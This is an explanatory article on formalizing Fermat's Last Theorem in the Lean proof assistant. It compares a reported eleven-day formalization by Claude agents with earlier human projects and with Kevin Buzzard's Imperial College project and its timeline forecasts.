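# Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: Claude's eleven-day formalization and the years forecast for human work

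## What it means to formalize a proof, and why Fermat's Last Theorem was a hard case

In August 2026 a team of AI agents at Anthropic, all running the company's model Claude, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The human project with the same goal began at Imperial College London in October 2024 with five years of funding. Its leader, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, did not claim in *On the ingredients for Fermat* (2024) that five years would be enough.

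Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT) is the statement that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, with help from his former student Richard Taylor. Hardly anyone in the field doubts that proof. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard put his confidence in it at 99.9%, though he is more suspicious of the mathematical literature than most of his colleagues. The human project and the Claude run aimed to formalize the proof, which means rewriting it in a language in which a computer can check every step.

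The history of Wiles's proof helps explain why anyone would want to formalize a proof. Wiles announced the result in June 1993, and several mathematicians began to check the manuscript. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, first alone and then with Taylor.

### A small theorem in Lean

Both projects used Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Definitions, statements and proofs are all code in Lean, and compiling the code checks each proof against its statement, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains. A beginners' guide from the Zuse Institute Berlin, ZIB (2024), starts with the fact that two even integers have an even sum. One way to write it is:

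```lean
theorem sum_of_two_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem and lists its assumptions: m and n are integers, hm is the assumption that m is even, and hn is the same for n. The second line is the claim. A proof should follow, but here there is only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles the file anyway and gives a warning. To finish the job, one replaces the `sorry` with three lines:

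```lean
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

A textbook would probably just call this result obvious. The Lean proof uses the definition of an even number as one of the form r + r. The first two lines unpack the assumptions to get an r with m = r + r and an s with n = s + s. The last line gives r + s as the number whose double is m + n, and leaves the remaining arithmetic to `omega`, an automatic procedure for such problems.

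Commands such as `obtain` and `omega` save the writer work by assembling a fully explicit proof in the background, which the kernel then checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a small program at the core of Lean, with only the machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check that they are correct. If a bug in `omega` produces an invalid proof, that proof must still pass the kernel's check. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't need to read the proof or consider who or what wrote it.

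The kernel accepts a proof if it follows from the definitions, the earlier theorems and the axioms, which Lean assumes without proof. Three axioms are standard. One makes two statements equal when each implies the other, another allows a choice of an element from any nonempty collection, and the third concerns treating related objects as equal. A `sorry` uses a further axiom that can prove anything, as Lean's documentation warns. A theorem can therefore look finished when a result it relies on indirectly has not been proved. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or indirectly. For a complete formalization, the list should contain only the standard three.

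None of this settles whether the statement means what its author intended. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, treats that as a separate question that Lean cannot answer. Mathlib, the community library of checked mathematics on which both FLT projects build, provides an example. Its *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* includes a strict version of the theorem, which can be stated over many number systems, and a relaxed version whose name in the code differs by one apostrophe. The relaxed version allows solutions in which a, b and c all have reciprocals in the system, or are such numbers multiplied by a common factor. Every nonzero rational number has a rational reciprocal, so over the rationals the relaxed version rules out nothing and is trivial to prove, while the strict version is as hard as FLT itself.

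Johan Commelin, a mathematician who helped lead an earlier large Lean project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, has warned that in general a definition can make a proof trivial, by malice or accident. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) describes the "test suite" that his team published alongside their proof, which let users try out the defined objects and see whether they behaved as they should. The team needed one because their theorem was about exotic objects. FLT is much less exposed to this risk because its statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Mathlib already contained that statement. If somebody defined elliptic curves wrongly halfway through the proof, the last line would still be a claim about whole numbers, and the kernel would still accept it only if it followed.

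Stating FLT in Lean is easy, and all the work lies in proving it. *Fermat's Last Theorem*, a page on Lean's website, poses the theorem as a challenge in a single line, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be.

Until recently people did that work by hand. When an AI system does it, it is called autoformalization. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture on mathematical discovery with AI, describes the method as training a language model to translate LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematical papers, into Lean. It reports that the method began working "in earnest" in 2026. The word "translate" is slightly misleading, because a paper leaves out a great deal that Lean needs.

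### The proof that had to be translated

Andrew Sutherland's MIT lecture notes, *Fermat's Last Theorem* (2022), set out the argument of Wiles and Taylor, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives the same chain of theorems as the outline of Claude's proof. A solution for exponent n gives a solution for every divisor d of n, because xⁿ is the d-th power of a whole-number power of x. Every n above 2 is divisible by 4 or an odd prime, so it is enough to prove the theorem for those exponents. Fermat proved the case of 4 and Euler the case of 3. The proof for the remaining primes is by contradiction, so suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5, where a, b and c are positive integers with no common factor.

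An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation of the form y² = a cubic in x, where the cubic has no repeated root. Out of the supposed counterexample one can build the curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ),

after swapping a and b or changing signs if necessary. Yves Hellegouarch wrote it down in 1972, but it carries the name of Gerhard Frey, who suggested in 1984 that such a curve would be too strange to exist. The strangeness shows in two numbers attached to the curve. Its discriminant, whose prime factors are the primes at which the curve degenerates, is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, so every odd prime in it occurs to a power divisible by p. Its conductor, which measures how badly the curve degenerates at each prime, contains each of those primes only once. (Mathematicians call a curve with this mild kind of degeneration semistable.) As p grows, the discriminant becomes absurdly large next to the conductor.

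The next step uses Mazur's theorem. Any two points on an elliptic curve can be added to get a third, and p² of the points with complex coordinates give zero when p copies of the point are added together. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute these p² points. Writing each permutation as a 2×2 matrix of numbers modulo p gives the curve's mod p representation. It is irreducible if no line of p points among the p² stays in place, as a set, under all the permutations. In the 1970s Barry Mazur proved strict limits on which elliptic curves can have such a line, and these limits imply that the Frey curve has none. Its mod p representation is therefore irreducible, as the last step of the proof requires.

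The other main object is the modular form, a function on the upper half of the complex plane with so much symmetry that very few such functions exist. Each one has a sequence of coefficients and a level, a whole number that determines which symmetries it must have. An elliptic curve is modular if there is a single modular form such that, for all but finitely many primes q, the number of points on the curve modulo q is q + 1 minus the form's q-th coefficient. There is no obvious reason why a cubic equation should have a matching modular form. Wiles proved that every semistable elliptic curve has one, which was enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced* (Darmon, 2007) recounts the proof for all elliptic curves over the rationals, which followed six years after Wiles's announcement.

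To show that a curve is modular, Wiles first looked for something weaker, a modular form whose coefficients agree with the curve's point counts modulo one prime. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem supplies such a form at the prime 3, provided that the curve's mod 3 representation is irreducible. The theorem applies at 3 because the group of invertible 2×2 matrices modulo 3 is solvable, meaning it can be built from commutative groups. For larger primes the group is not solvable, and no similar theorem was available.

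Modularity lifting then turns agreement modulo a prime into exact agreement. This is the central step of Wiles's proof, and Sutherland calls it by far the most difficult. It compares two rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication. The ring R describes all the representations that reduce to the given one modulo the prime and meet a list of technical conditions. The ring T describes those that come from modular forms. Wiles and Taylor proved that R = T, so every representation that meets the conditions, including the curve's, comes from a modular form.

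If a curve's mod 3 representation is reducible, Langlands–Tunnell gives no starting form. Wiles handled this case with the 3–5 switch. A semistable curve's mod 3 and mod 5 representations cannot both be reducible, because the curves for which both are reducible fall into four known families, none of which contains a semistable curve. The mod 5 representation is therefore irreducible, but it is not yet known to come from a modular form. Wiles showed that a second semistable curve has the same mod 5 representation and an irreducible mod 3 representation. Langlands–Tunnell and modularity lifting show that this second curve is modular. Because the two curves share their mod 5 representation, the second curve's modular form also agrees with the first curve modulo 5, and modularity lifting at 5 then shows that the first curve is modular.

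The Frey curve is therefore modular, with a form whose level is the curve's conductor, the product of the primes dividing abc. In 1986 Ken Ribet had proved a level-lowering theorem. If the mod p representation is irreducible, there is another form that agrees with the curve modulo p, and its level excludes every prime whose exponent in the discriminant is divisible by p. For the Frey curve, this removes every odd prime and lowers the level to 2. But the space of modular forms of the required kind at level 2 contains only zero, so the Frey curve and the counterexample it came from cannot exist.

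### Long proofs and hard definitions

The two 1995 papers run to 129 pages, 109 by Wiles and 20 by Taylor and Wiles. The proof also depends on cited results by Mazur, Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet, and the papers behind those results cite others in turn. Mazur's theorem alone takes more than 100 pages of hard geometry. Four years before the Claude run, Buzzard (2022) estimated in his talk *Formalising Fermat* that the shortest known proof would fill many thousands of pages if written out in full for a reader with an undergraduate degree. FLT was one of the 100 theorems on the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk's well-known list of challenges for proof assistants, and Buzzard guessed that it needed perhaps a couple of orders of magnitude more mathematics than the other 99 put together.

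A published proof can lean on all that literature with a number in square brackets. A Lean proof can lean only on what somebody has already formalized. In April 2024 Mathlib covered most of an undergraduate degree and some material from master's and early doctoral courses, and Wiles's references start well beyond that. Some of them lie outside the expertise of any one number theorist. Buzzard admitted in the 2022 talk that he did not understand Langlands's harmonic analysis well enough to supervise a formalization of it. (The Imperial project later chose a more modern proof that avoids both Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet, though not Mazur.)

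Length is only part of the difficulty, and possibly not the larger part. People had formalized very long proofs before, but Buzzard pointed out that these were mostly about simple things such as spheres, planar graphs and finite groups. For example, the odd order theorem is about finite groups, and so are nearly all the lemmas in its proof, which runs to hundreds of pages. Once Lean or a similar system has a good definition of a finite group, formalizers can start proving the lemmas. FLT is about whole numbers, but every known proof uses analysis, geometry, topology and algebra, with new kinds of object to define at each stage.

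Two Lean projects from 2019 show how much the difficulty of formalization depends on the objects involved. In the first, Buzzard, Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized the definition of a perfectoid space, a structure from arithmetic geometry for which Peter Scholze had won a Fields Medal the year before. In the second, members of the Lean community formalized a new and widely discussed proof that settled the sensitivity conjecture, a famous open question about true-or-false functions. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) describes both. The sensitivity proof took days and fewer than 450 lines. The perfectoid definition took months and thousands of lines, and the team had still proved no serious theorem about perfectoid spaces. The only example they could construct was the empty one, as Buzzard recalled in *What is the point of computers?* (2021). The comparison isn't quite clean, since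 the sensitivity proof was unusually short and could reuse linear algebra from an earlier project. Still, *Formalising perfectoid spaces* (2019), the team's own paper, makes the same distinction between handling sophisticated objects and handling a long proof about simple ones.

Definitions take a lot of work partly because they rest on other definitions, each of which needs theorems before it makes sense. A definition must also be usable, so anyone who adds one to Mathlib must also add basic theorems about it, partly to show that it works. Choices made years earlier can get in the way. When Anthony Bordg, Wenda Li and Lawrence Paulson defined schemes, the basic building blocks of modern algebraic geometry, in the rival proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, they could not use its existing theory of rings and had to develop another one. In 2022 Buzzard thought that nobody knew whether the new theory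 would support more advanced work. The kernel does not help with these problems, because it accepts awkward definitions as readily as good ones.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which finished in July 2022, was the first strong evidence that Lean could be used to formalize a deep theorem about complicated objects. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023) reports that Scholze asked for his theorem to be formalized because he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM" while working on the proof, and he suspected that readers would have the same trouble. The project persuaded Buzzard that it should be possible to prove FLT in Lean, "or at least to start".

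A missing definition also holds up a human team in a way that a missing proof does not, because the theorem can't be stated without it. When only the proof is missing, the team can state the theorem, write `sorry` and carry on, as Buzzard did with Mazur's theorem, whose statement he had formalized by April 2024. He said in the same talk that speakers at the London Number Theory Seminar were proving results "week in week out" that nobody could yet even state in Lean. After the project started, he and several collaborators spent most of 2025 defining one space of automorphic forms, the generalized modular forms that his chosen route requires, and proving that it is finite-dimensional, which mathematicians had known since the 1960s. The project's rules allowed him to assume this fact, as he explained in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, but he wanted some of the main objects of the proof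 to be in Mathlib.

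## How long large proofs took to formalize by hand, 2005 to 2023

In 2005 the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed that researchers formalize Wiles's proof, though they had almost nothing to build on. David Delahaye and Micaela Mayero formalized the case of exponent 4 that year in the proof assistant Coq, and Roelof Oosterhuis formalized exponents 3 and 4 in Isabelle for a master's thesis at Groningen in 2007. The Isabelle proofs use only facts about the integers, as Oosterhuis (2026) explains in *Exponents 3 and 4 of Fermat's Last Theorem*. The modern proof relies on Fermat's and Euler's work for these two cases, so formalizing them made no progress on the hard part.

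Freek Wiedijk's web page *Formalizing 100 Theorems* uses a "top 100" list from 1999 that includes FLT. Wiedijk did not choose the theorems himself and calls the list "rather arbitrary". Most of the theorems are elementary. He underlines the difficult ones and reports a colleague's opinion that the rest are no serious challenge "given a week or two".

Progress on the list was therefore a poor guide to FLT. In February 2020, when the count stood at 95, Buzzard wrote in a blog post that "FLT is just silly" and that the field needed new challenges (quoted in Karatarakis 2024, *A formalization of Deligne's theorem*). One of the ten he suggested was only to state a theorem of Pierre Deligne, which attaches representations like those in Wiles's proof to modular forms. Wiles's proof needs a special case of this theorem, and Buzzard thought that even the statement was "a million miles away from anything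 in any theorem prover". The count reached 98 by September 2022 and 99 by February 2023, when *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Kingdon 2023) called the remaining theorem "a bit of a white whale".

People who discussed formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in these years tended to describe the size of the task in words rather than numbers. Wiedijk (2022), in *Towards formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem*, called it one of the "Grand Challenges" of the field and proposed starting with definitions and statements and leaving the proofs for later. Karatarakis, his doctoral student, expected that a full formalization would take "a very long time" and need many specialists from different fields. Anyone who wanted an estimate in years had to work it out from the large proofs already formalized.

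### Five finished projects

The earliest of these was the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, announced a formal proof in Coq in December 2004, as the journal Science reported.

Gonthier then led a team that formalized the odd order theorem, which says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved it in 1963. Slides from the Topos Institute (2023) list a 255-page original proof, 20 years of proofreading and a revised text of 240 pages. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, by Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, reports that the formalization took six years. It was completed on 20 September 2012, according to the announcement quoted in Germoni's *Des erreurs,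 des preuves, des caractères et un Coq* (2013).

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for years and then quit, exhausted, as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Hales started a formalization project, Flyspeck, to bypass the referees. It had to cover a 300-page text and three computer programs. One program lists every planar graph that could describe a counterexample, another rules those graphs out, and the third proves about a thousand inequalities. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours in July and August 2014, according to Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

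The Liquid Tensor Experiment took roughly eighteen months, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Scholze's June 2021 progress report was titled "Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment", which puts the start in December 2020. Buzzard says the result was 85,000 lines long, built on top of Mathlib, which by then had about a million lines.

The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture took much less time to formalize. It is the claim that a small number of shifted copies of a subgroup cover any finite set whose elements have unusually few distinct sums. Terence Tao and three co-authors proved it in November 2023, and a team of more than 20 people that Tao organized finished formalizing the proof in Lean about three weeks later. In an interview that Bailey (2026) quotes in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Tao says that the team broke the proof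 into many small steps and each person proved one of them. Because Lean checked their work, he did not have to go through it line by line.

| Theorem | Dates | People | Size of source and code | Main objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | finished December 2004 | Gonthier, with Benjamin Werner | about 60,000 lines | planar maps |
| Odd order theorem | 2006 to September 2012 | 15 authors | 240-page revised source; about 150,000 lines | finite groups |
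| Kepler conjecture | January 2003 to August 2014 | 22 authors | 300-page source and three programs; about 500,000 lines | balls, planar graphs, inequalities |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | December 2020 to July 2022 | Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and others | 85,000 lines | liquid vector spaces |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | November to December 2023 | more than 20 | source of roughly 30 pages | finite sets, entropy |

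Flyspeck's start and end dates are open to interpretation. Hales announced the project in January 2003, but Hales and colleagues say that major work on the text began only in 2008, with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. The text therefore took either six or eleven years, depending on which date counts as the start. The end date is slightly open to interpretation because the proof is split between two systems. The classification of the graphs is a theorem in Isabelle, while the rest of the proof is in HOL Light. The team translated the statement of the classification into HOL Light by hand and assumed it there. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

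### From pages to years

Hales estimates that Flyspeck took 20 work-years, which is 15 pages per work-year for a 300-page text. Buzzard put FLT at "many thousands" of pages. On a low reading of 2,000 to 3,000 pages, it would take 133 to 200 work-years at Flyspeck's rate.

The estimate for the odd order theorem is different. If all 15 authors had worked full-time on the formalization for six years, the effort would come to 90 work-years, or 2.7 pages per work-year. They surely worked less than that, and the middle row below uses a guess that they gave it a third of their time.

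| Rate taken from | Pages per work-year | Work-years for 2,000 pages | Work-years for 3,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 15 | 133 | 200 |
| Odd order theorem, 15 people at one-third time | 8 | 250 | 375 |
| Odd order theorem, 15 people full-time | 2.7 | 750 | 1,125 |

A full-time team of fifteen would need 9 to 13 years at the first rate and 50 to 75 at the last. The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project suggests a shorter time. Its contributors formalized about ten pages a week, so they could formalize 2,000 to 3,000 pages in four to six years if they kept up that pace and could follow the mathematics. A forecaster in 2023 could therefore have defended any estimate from about four years to 75, depending on which project they used as a precedent.

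More data would not have narrowed this range much, because page count is a poor measure of work. While Hales was preparing the Kepler proof for formalization, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a different way to divide space into cells. Hales rewrote the proof around it, which cut the text to about 300 pages but added cases and lengthened the computations. The 300 pages leave out an 84-page appendix of extra details that the team wrote during the formalization. Buzzard's count for FLT is also not directly comparable, since it includes the background results.

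The work-years are not uniform either. Much of Flyspeck's effort went into mathematics that had little to do with any proof assistant. Each week Hales asked himself whether it would help more to revise the proof or to formalize the version he had, and until shortly before the end he always decided to revise. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one, which was in the most technically difficult part of the text. It also had to verify the three programs. Hales found it "a very unpleasant experience" to verify code that had been translated several times from an old Java program he had written without formalization in mind. The odd order team worked from a polished source. A team formalizing FLT would too, and it would have no large computations to check, so Flyspeck's rate is probably too slow for FLT.

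Part of the time spent on Flyspeck and the odd order theorem went into libraries that later projects could reuse, at least if they used the same proof assistant. Hales and colleagues report that Flyspeck drove much of the growth of HOL Light's library, which gained a large theory of geometry, convexity and integration. The odd order team also built reusable libraries. The formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa proof built on Mathlib. Estimates that assume a fixed number of pages per year don't account for this reuse, so they overstate how long later projects would take.

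For FLT, however, there was little existing work to build on. In 2022 Chris Birkbeck was still developing the classical theory of modular forms in Lean, and María Inés de Frutos Fernández was starting on local class field theory, another prerequisite. Projects also had to choose how reusable to make their results. Flyspeck mostly proved lemmas in the narrow form it needed, and it avoided matrices and integration on curved surfaces. Mathlib asks contributors to state results as generally as possible, as Karatarakis explains. Work done to that standard takes longer per page of the source, but other projects can reuse it.

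Large formalizations can also involve volunteers, so any estimate of total hours is rough. Flyspeck had groups in Munich, Pittsburgh and Hanoi, as well as independent contributors, and five doctoral theses were directly related to it. The size of the team is not fixed in advance either. Hales points out that a formal proof of any lemma advances the project, no matter who produced it or how, which later applied to AI as well. Extra people could shorten the calendar time without changing the total work. For FLT, the limit was probably the number of people who knew both the number theory and Lean, which none of the rates above measures.

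The biggest omission is the kind of mathematics involved. Both rates in the table and the four-to-six-year figure come from proofs about fairly simple objects. Of the five projects, only the Liquid Tensor Experiment dealt with objects at all comparable to those in Wiles's proof. That makes it the most relevant precedent, but it is also the hardest to use because its eighteen months of "sustained community effort" can't be converted into work-years.

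## The Imperial College project and how long it was expected to take

In September 2022, two years before his project started, Buzzard told a conference on AI and theorem proving that formalizers were "a long way" from a full proof of FLT. He thought they could probably, "within 5 years", reduce the proof to "several highly nontrivial statements about 20th century mathematical objects". The results he planned to assume included Mazur's theorem and others from Langlands's harmonic analysis and class field theory, which describes the extensions of a number system that have commutative symmetry groups. Somebody would still have to prove all of these in Lean, and he didn't estimate how long that would take.

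The following June, Ericson (2023) made a much bolder forecast on the Lean community's chat forum. In *Will FLT be formalized soon?*, he suggested that Terence Tao could formalize the whole proof alone in two weeks. Jireh Loreaux called the idea "ludicrous". Johan Commelin asked Ericson to imagine someone just writing out the proof in ordinary English, able to use any result already formalized in any system without further work, and with experts who answered each email within a minute. Even at 100 pages a day, a pace he thought nobody could keep up, that person would in two weeks write 1,400 of the several thousand pages needed. Claude later took eleven days, but Commelin was surely right about how fast a person can write.

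Joseph Myers added that formalizers ten times faster than their colleagues might cut the work from 500 person-years to 50, or from 100 to 10. He meant these numbers to illustrate a point about productivity, not as estimates. Ericson also mentioned a "current assessment of say around 2030 for a team", but did not say whose it was.

In August 2023 Buzzard announced on Twitter that he had a grant to begin the work. He wrote that it would free him from teaching and administration for five years, "which I suspect will not be enough to get it done", but that he expected to make "a big dent in it". A comment on the play-money prediction market question *Will we have a formalized proof of the Modularity theorem by 2029-05-01?* quotes the announcement.

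The official news came in October. Buzzard wrote on Mastodon (xenaproject, 2023) that he did not know whether five years would be enough for the whole proof, and that much would depend on who else joined. He was confident only about the reduction. Once the project had proved the version of R = T that it needed, it would be time "to re-assess".

Buzzard launched the project on 30 April 2024, in the middle of a seminar talk. In the written announcement he said he had "absolutely no feeling" for how long the full formalization would take. In the talk he said he expected the modularity lifting theorem alone to take "several years", and that he would probably then start on Mazur's theorem himself if nobody else had. That plan leaves very little of the five years for Mazur's theorem, and none for the other theorems he was assuming.

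### What the grant was for

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funding body, gave Buzzard £1 million to run the project for five years. The funding began in October 2024 and, according to the project's description, ends in September 2029.

When Buzzard wrote the proposal in 2023, a typical formalization project covered at most a few hundred pages and had several authors. He recalled in April 2026 that formalizing 2,000 pages of technical mathematics did not seem impossible, but "it would just clearly take a very long time". He therefore proposed to prove in Lean that FLT follows from a list of theorems known by the end of the 1980s, which the project would assume without proof. He summarized this as formalizing Wiles's paper "but not the references", although he did not plan to follow Wiles's argument.

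The cut-off date let Buzzard skip a great deal of proving, but he still had to formalize the definitions used in the old theorems' statements. In the Mastodon post, he expected that even defining R, T and the map between them would take a long time. One of the objects he needed, the Hilbert modular form, had never been formalized in any proof assistant.

In his September 2026 post on Xena, he describes two other things he promised the EPSRC. One was a series of contributions to Mathlib that would add fundamental objects from modern number theory. The other, which he considers perhaps the most important part, was a dynamic document in which people could explore the modern proof. He imagines a reader starting from FLT and opening each step to see what lies behind it.

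These promises fit his reasons for choosing FLT. He wanted to test what Lean could do, to formalize ideas from the Langlands program in it (conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with automorphic forms), and to make the proof interactive. He also partly wanted to check that the proof was correct, but he told his audience in 2026 not to take that reason too seriously.

The extra aims take time because Mathlib's reviewers have to accept each contribution and the project must maintain its own early code until the end. Old code is not guaranteed to work with new versions of Lean or Mathlib, because the developers are still learning how to improve the system. A team that wanted only a finished proof could stay on one version of each and ignore later changes.

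People describing the grant have often left out the word "reduction". In January 2024 a commenter on the prediction market wrote that Buzzard had received a million pounds to "fully formalise" Wiles's proof in five years. Another commenter corrected this by quoting the proposal, which calls a full formalization "gigantic" and proposes reducing it to formalizing results from the 1980s. The German magazine Spektrum made the same simplification after the Claude run, writing that Buzzard had wanted to formalize the theorem with £1 million and five years.

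### The route planned with Richard Taylor

Buzzard preferred algebra to analysis, and algebra had also been more successful in Mathlib. He asked Richard Taylor for the cleanest route to FLT in the 2020s, "ideally with as little analysis as possible". The project follows the route Taylor suggested, which builds on ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger.

Like Wiles's proof, the route begins with a supposed counterexample for a prime exponent p of at least 5, its Frey curve and the curve's mod p representation. Mazur's theorem again shows that this representation is irreducible. Buzzard calls it "hardly ramified". A representation ramifies at a prime q if certain symmetries attached to q, called inertia, have any effect on it. The Frey curve's representation can ramify only at 2 and p, because every odd prime in the curve's discriminant occurs to a power divisible by p.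 Its behaviour at 2 and p is unusually mild.

At this point Wiles proved that the Frey curve was modular and used Ribet's theorem to get a contradiction. Taylor's route works with the representation directly and shows that no irreducible, hardly ramified representation can exist:

1. Find a second elliptic curve that has the same mod p representation as the Frey curve, and whose representation modulo another prime has a simple form that mathematicians already know to be modular. There may be no such curve over the rationals. A theorem of Laurent Moret-Bailly supplies one over a larger number system F, which comes from adding to the rationals a root of a polynomial with only real roots.
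2. Apply modularity lifting at the other prime. This shows that the second curve is modular over F, possibly after making F larger. The mod p representation that the two curves share is then modular over F too.
3. Lift the mod p representation to one whose entries are p-adic numbers, which carry information modulo every power of p. The lift must have no ramification at new primes. A second use of modularity lifting shows that it is also modular over a suitable F.
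4. Use a trick of Taylor's to place the lift in a family that has one representation for each prime. The members of the family match one another and are all as mildly ramified as the original.
5. Take the member of the family at 3 and reduce it modulo 3. Methods of Jean-Marc Fontaine show that the number field attached to the result has a small discriminant for its degree. Andrew Odlyzko's bounds then force the degree to be small, too small for the member at 3 to be irreducible. This is the contradiction.

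The first two steps resemble Wiles's 3–5 switch, except that Wiles could stay over the rationals, where the Langlands–Tunnell theorem gave him a starting form.

Besides Mazur's theorem, Taylor's route needs cyclic base change, a hard theorem of analysis that carries automorphic forms from one number field to certain larger ones. Buzzard knows of no proof of FLT that avoids either. He planned to state and assume both theorems, and hoped that others would take on the proofs.

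The lifting theorem in steps 2 and 3 is also more general than the one Wiles had in 1993, which worked only for classical modular forms. The modern version concerns automorphic forms over fields such as F. These are more abstract, but one version of them is easy to define and requires no analysis. It starts from a quaternion algebra, a four-dimensional number system in which the order of multiplication matters. One builds a finite set from this algebra, and an automorphic form of this kind is a function that assigns a complex number to each element of the set.

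This choice makes the reduction much smaller than the full task. The argument relies on a theorem that attaches a representation to each of these forms. Stating the theorem requires only the forms and the representations, but proving it also requires moduli spaces of abelian varieties, Shimura varieties (higher-dimensional relatives of the curves that classify elliptic curves) and a lot of cohomology. Mathematicians proved the theorem by the 1980s, so the project can state and assume it without defining Shimura varieties. Buzzard thought in 2024 that the statement was within reach and that the proof would be "a huge amount of work".

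Taylor's route was harder to plan for because nobody had written it up as of April 2024, so Buzzard had to produce the text himself. A team that followed Wiles's proof could have started from one of its polished expositions, which are much like the text the odd order team used.

### Progress by mid-2026

The text is a blueprint, a human-readable plan that breaks a proof into small linked statements. Software written by Patrick Massot turns the plan into a graph, in which a blue node marks a statement ready to be formalized. Buzzard planned to write detailed proofs of intermediate results so that anyone who knew some Lean could pick a blue node and translate it. If the code compiled, he could accept it without worrying that its writer was a crank or had misunderstood the mathematics.

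In April 2024, Mathlib lacked even standard textbook facts used on the first page of the argument, such as the semistability of the Frey curve. About 30 people contributed code at first, all of whom Buzzard knew. By early 2026, the project had accepted code from just over 60 people, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. When Buzzard returned from a week of camping in August 2025, he found 7,000 unread messages about the proof.

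Formalizing the finite-dimensionality theorem took most of 2025. Buzzard worked on it with Salvatore Mercuri, Matthew Jasper, Maddy Crim, William Coram, Yaël Dillies and others. The theorem says that a space of the automorphic forms described above is finite-dimensional, and its proof reduces to showing that the set on which the forms are defined is finite. By April 2026 the Lean proof contained no `sorry`, the team was writing a paper about it, and the main definitions were being added to Mathlib.

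At least six people needed most of a year to formalize this one theorem from the 1960s and the definitions it rests on, which is a useful measure of the project's speed. Assuming the theorem without proof would probably have saved Buzzard much less than a year, because he would still have needed the definitions.

In 2026 he turned to the list of assumptions, aiming for an exact statement of the form "these theorems from the 1980s imply FLT", with a detailed proof on paper. In a graduate course at Imperial, he reduced FLT to statements from the 1980s plus one modularity lifting theorem, and saw nothing that particularly worried him. Three more lectures on the lifting theorem were to follow in the next term. After that, he or his doctoral student Andrew Yang, who had already made some progress on the formal proof, would start work on it. He hoped to have a good blueprint of the whole reduction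 by the end of 2026, with "a fair amount of formalization work" still to do.

By the middle of 2026, about a third of the funded period had passed and the formal proof of the central theorem had barely begun. Buzzard had always expected this theorem to take several years, and he had spent the first part of the grant on the objects it needs. The remaining work was harder to share out. In April he said that contributors to the next stage would probably need to be at least doctoral students in number theory, which rules out many of the volunteers who could help with the earlier material.

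Buzzard's comments on the schedule from this period seem at first to conflict. Science News reports that the project reached a major milestone in January 2026, when "we proved that a certain thing was finite", presumably the theorem about automorphic forms. It also reports that the effort involved had made him doubt whether the project would finish in its "targeted timeline of five years". Yet in April he told an audience in Exeter that he was "still confident" of reaching the 1980s by 2029.

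The simplest explanation is that the two comments refer to different goals. The magazine describes the project as an attempt to formalize FLT and does not mention the reduction, so the doubt may be about the full proof. If so, it is the same doubt he had expressed since 2023. He may instead have been worried about the reduction when he spoke to the magazine, and writing out the argument for his course may have reassured him.

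### Where the figure of ten years may come from

The common claim that a human team would have needed about ten years to formalize the whole proof has no clear primary source. The figure does not appear in any of Buzzard's forecasts. Of the forecasts considered here, only one gives a date for the whole proof, and it is not Buzzard's.

| Date | Forecaster | Reduction to the 1980s | Whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|
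| September 2022 | Buzzard | likely "within 5 years" | "a long way" off |
| June 2023 | Ericson | no forecast | "around 2030 for a team" |
| August 2023 | Buzzard | no forecast | suspects that five years is too short |
| October 2023 | Buzzard | "achievable" with the grant | does not know whether five years is enough |
| April 2024 | Buzzard | the least he promised for five years | does not claim to finish within five years |
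| April 2026 | Buzzard | "confident" of 2029 | sees no real path to it by 2029 |

Later accounts do not give the ten-year figure either. Anthropic wrote only that people expected the formalization "to take years", and Spektrum gave five years. Myers mentioned ten person-years in the forum discussion, but that was the lowest of his four illustrative numbers and measured labour rather than elapsed time.

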